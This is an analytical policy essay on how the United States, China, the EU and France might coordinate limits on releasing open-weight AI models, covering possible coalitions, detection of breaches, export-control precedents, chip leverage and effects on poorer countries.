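Other countries often build on these developers' models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, note that the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think uses Alibaba's Qwen, as does a model that Rio de Janeiro's city government published in June. If Alibaba stopped publishing, their developers could keep improving the Qwen versions they already have but would have no stronger base to start from. As training gets cheaper, more countries will produce base models of their own, so an agreement would need a way to add members.

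### Four possible coalitions

The value of a coalition depends on the best developer it leaves out. If *L* is the time by which a developer's best open model trails the best closed models, the extra delay a coalition buys is

$$\text{delay} = L_{\text{best outsider}} - L_{\text{best open developer}}$$

By Raschka's figures, Moonshot's best open model was 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, well ahead of any American open model. If the United States alone limited releases, Moonshot's model would still be the best open one, so the limit would add no delay.

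| Coalition | Releases it would stop | Best developers left out | Main cost to its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| US alone | Meta's and Amazon's | Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral | American developers lose users and influence to Chinese ones |
| US and EU | Mistral's as well | The Chinese developers | France weakens Mistral and gets little safety in return |
| US and China | All but Mistral's | Mistral | Chinese developers lose foreign customers, and Washington probably has to offer Beijing something |
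| US, China and France (all host states) | All current releases near the frontier | None today | Slow negotiations, and a common test that all three must accept |

An American limit would still have some value. It would stop Meta from retaking the lead it held in 2024, and stop a failing American company from publishing the weights of its closed flagship model. Adding the EU would bring in a second large market, which matters to Chinese developers that sell online access there, but people can download Moonshot's weights without buying anything from the company.

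An agreement between the United States and China would do far more, though it would leave Mistral free to publish. Mistral's Large 4 matched GLM-5.3 on one programming test two months after GLM-5.3 came out. One test is thin evidence, but it suggests that an agreement without France would at first delay comparable open models by only a couple of months. The United States would do better to settle with China first, because France could then no longer object that a limit would favour Chinese models over Mistral's.

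### Which breaches could other governments detect?

An open release is easy to find because the developer wants people to download it, whereas arms inspectors usually look for things that a government has hidden. Other governments can then test the model themselves, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. The weights are already public by then, so outside testing can deter a breach, but only the developer's own government is well placed to prevent one.

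| Breach | How other governments would learn of it | Whom they could punish |
|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes without permission | From the download page, within hours | The developer |
| A government approves a model that should have failed | By downloading and testing it | That government, through trade or diplomacy |
| Someone leaks the weights anonymously | The file is public, but its source may not be | The leaker, if records or marks in the file identify one |
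| A developer stages a theft of its own weights | The file looks like any other leak | Possibly nobody |
| A developer trains a model in an unlisted data centre | Perhaps only when the weights appear | The developer, if it publishes under its own name |

Governments could argue for months about an approval. A regulator that wanted to help its own industry could test a model with only half-hearted fine-tuning and declare it safe. An agreement would need to specify how thorough the testing must be, and ideally it would let each side's testers examine the other's models before release.

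A developer can make leaks easier to trace by giving each customer a slightly different copy. When a Mistral model leaked in January 2024, the company's chief executive said the leaked copy carried a watermark. But a careful leaker could weaken such marks by fine-tuning the weights before releasing them.

A staged theft is harder to prove, because the evidence is on the developer's servers and the developer's government controls access to them. An agreement could avoid the question of intent by penalising any developer whose restricted weights become public. That would punish real victims of theft, but it would give every developer a strong reason to protect its weights.

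A developer that trained a model in an unlisted data centre could surprise its regulator with the finished product, though the training itself wouldn't break a release limit. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips. At roughly 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking, they would draw about 8 megawatts. Thousands of ordinary data centres use that much power, so satellite images would be little help in finding one used for training. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is enough power for nearly 200 training runs of this size at once, although many of the chips may be slower than Mistral's.

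*The Open Weight Paradox* proposes using chips with "attestation", which would certify what kind of work they had done. An international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system. Inspectors could then learn of a large training run before anyone published the resulting model. But the chips already in use would need replacing or adapting, and China may not trust American chips that record how they are used and report it. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

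### The Wassenaar precedent

Governments already coordinate export controls on software through the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996. Its 42 members include the United States, France and Russia, but not China. Members agree by consensus on a list of sensitive products, and each applies the list through its own laws. The arrangement has no way to punish a member that applies the list badly.

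The Wassenaar Arrangement's control list exempts software "in the public domain", on the same principle as the American and European exclusions for published software. Members would have to write an exception to this rule, which they have had from the start, before they could control open weights through Wassenaar.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, had trouble controlling even software that was not public. In December 2013 they added controls on tools for creating and operating "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to extract data or run an attacker's code. The controls were aimed mainly at companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. Security researchers pointed out that the wording could also cover tools for authorised security testing and the technical details a researcher sends to warn a foreign company of a flaw.

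When BIS proposed American rules in May 2015, it received hundreds of comments, most of them critical, and went back to renegotiate. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal uncertainty. In 2017 the members added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The American controls took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

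A limit on models that can build exploits could have the same problem if it also restricted private sharing among defenders. A rule that covered only publishing weights would avoid much of it.

Wassenaar would be a poor place to negotiate after an attack, because China is not a member and Russia can block any decision. In 2024 the United States and several allies adopted similar controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment without waiting for Wassenaar. The three host states could do the same for model weights, each passing its own law with the same test.

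### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They put more in writing after President Xi's visit to Washington in September, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. Each announces a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government calls it AI.

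CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it.

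The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

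None of these reported commitments would stop anyone from publishing weights. After an attack, American investigators could still use the incident channel to ask for DeepSeek's records, or to warn Beijing that a model Z.AI was about to publish had a dangerous ability. But the channel only helps if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

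### Would biology be easier?

Amodei doubts that China would readily agree to mandatory testing of all capable models, but he is more hopeful about limited cooperation against biological weapons.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 is a good precedent for an international limit. The Council, including China and the United States, adopted it unanimously in 2004, and it requires every country to keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. An engineered virus could spread to the country that published the model, so neither government gains from helping an amateur make one. Hacking is different because both countries' intelligence agencies want good hacking tools.

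A biological limit would also cost developers less, because Moonshot could filter its training data and still publish a good programming model.

Biological disarmament is a less encouraging precedent. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. The treaty has no inspections, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added them. A limit on publishing weights would be easier to check than a ban on secret laboratories, because other governments could test any published weights.

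The two governments would still have to agree on a test without giving each other a list of the most useful steps for making a weapon. Each could run its own secret tests and share only the results, or both could use harmless stand-ins like those in *Deep Ignorance*. Either method would require some trust.

Amodei's claim is therefore plausible, and biology seems the most likely subject for a first release limit that includes China. But neither government has publicly proposed such a limit, and a limit on biology would not help prevent an attack on a hospital's computers.

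### Chips as leverage

Washington's one strong source of pressure on Chinese developers is their need for American chips. US law already restricted sales of the best chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in other countries. Earlier in November, Moonshot was reportedly seeking Nvidia chips through European cloud companies (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Nvidia had also begun limiting such rentals. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia's partners faced a quota of 51% non-Chinese business.

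On 19 November BIS closed much of this route. Its interim rule treats remote access to powerful chips as an export, so Chinese companies need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power abroad. Existing arrangements must be licensed or ended by 17 February 2027, as AIAIAI.FYI reports.

The rule could slow Moonshot's releases. The company expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the company cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027 (Faisal, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, 2026).

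If a developer releases a model every *T* months, its newest model is on average *T*/2 months old, so going from six months to 12 between releases would add roughly three months to Moonshot's average lag behind closed models. Other developers could fill some of that gap. Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is also late, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. But on 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

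Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could be up to nine months behind their competitors. That would give defenders more time, but Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of chip controls failed to open a lasting gap. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators say more controls will only make the country's companies more self-sufficient.

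The November rule's bigger weakness as a limit on open releases is that it restricts Chinese companies whether or not they publish their weights, so it gives Moonshot no reason to keep any private. It may even encourage publication, since a chip shortage is one reason Chinese developers publish weights.

Washington could offer chip licences to Chinese developers that submit their models for testing and hold back those that fail. Beijing would probably have to approve, and it might refuse. It has discouraged its own companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips, even though they are better than the Chinese alternatives. The offer would also lose value as Chinese chips improved. Still, it is the most concrete concession the United States could make in exchange for a release limit. New controls without an offer could damage the talks, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) already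 list the latest controls among the threats to better relations.

### Pressure on hosts and hold-out countries

The United States could also pressure the companies that distribute Chinese models. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, reports that by early September the administration was considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting these models. Under such an order, Hugging Face, Amazon and Microsoft would probably remove them at once. Sharma notes that every restriction Congress has passed, such as a December 2025 order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days, works through the government's own purchasing. She thinks a true ban on downloading might not be lawful.

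Foreign hosts would be harder to reach, but many depend on American banks or chips. The Treasury could threaten to cut a European cloud company off from American banks if it offered a banned model, and the company would probably give in. Alibaba, which runs ModelScope, would face conflicting pressure from Washington and Beijing, because a 2021 Chinese law lets people sue companies that carry out foreign sanctions against China.

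Small countries are also open to pressure. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei's chips, then retracted the announcement within a day after American objections. If a developer near the frontier emerged in such a country, Washington could probably stop an open release by threatening the country's chip supply. France would be much harder to threaten, and China harder still.

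Rewards might work better than threats. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Its members later created a fund to help poorer countries comply, and eventually every UN member joined. A coalition on open weights could similarly offer members subsidised computing power and early access to the best closed models for repairing their software. These benefits would make joining worth more than staying out, though they wouldn't stop a country outside the coalition from uploading model weights.

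### Would a limit drive users to less supervised models?

*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that restricting open models without a supervised alternative may move risk instead of reducing it, because people would turn to informal copies, smuggled chips and providers outside Western rules, where nobody could see what they were doing. An article in Tech Policy Press warns that broad export controls could push activity to more permissive countries and make models harder to track.

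*The Open Weight Paradox* gives two examples of people evading restrictions. One is an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025. The other is a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Neither example shows that a limit on publishing weights would increase dangerous use. An employee who secretly uses a chatbot to write emails is a very different problem from a criminal with an exploit-building model.

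Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after Washington cut foreigners off from Fable 5 in June, and advertised that anyone could use the model regardless of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that Chinese open models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before the Fable order, and low prices probably explain much of it. The order restricted closed models, so it pushed people away from services that a provider could monitor.

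A limit on open-weight releases could push some users toward monitored services. Someone who runs an open model at home is already unsupervised, so switching to another download site changes little. If no stronger open model were available, some users would stay with an older one and others would pay for a monitored closed service.

The objection is strongest against a limit that leaves out China. If the United States banned its own developers from releasing open-weight models, their users would move to Moonshot and Z.AI, and Washington would lose what influence it has over how developers test open-weight models. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that controls applying only to foreigners would end open access, because a developer would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded the weights.

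Even a limit that covered every host state would hurt poorer countries. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites a study that found that only 30 countries have public cloud data centres offering the chips AI needs. The others can't train a strong model, but many can adapt an open one. Without new open releases, a hospital system in one of those countries would have to send patients' data to an American or Chinese company, or keep using an ageing model. A coalition could reduce this harm by letting vetted institutions run private copies and by continuing to allow open releases below the danger threshold.
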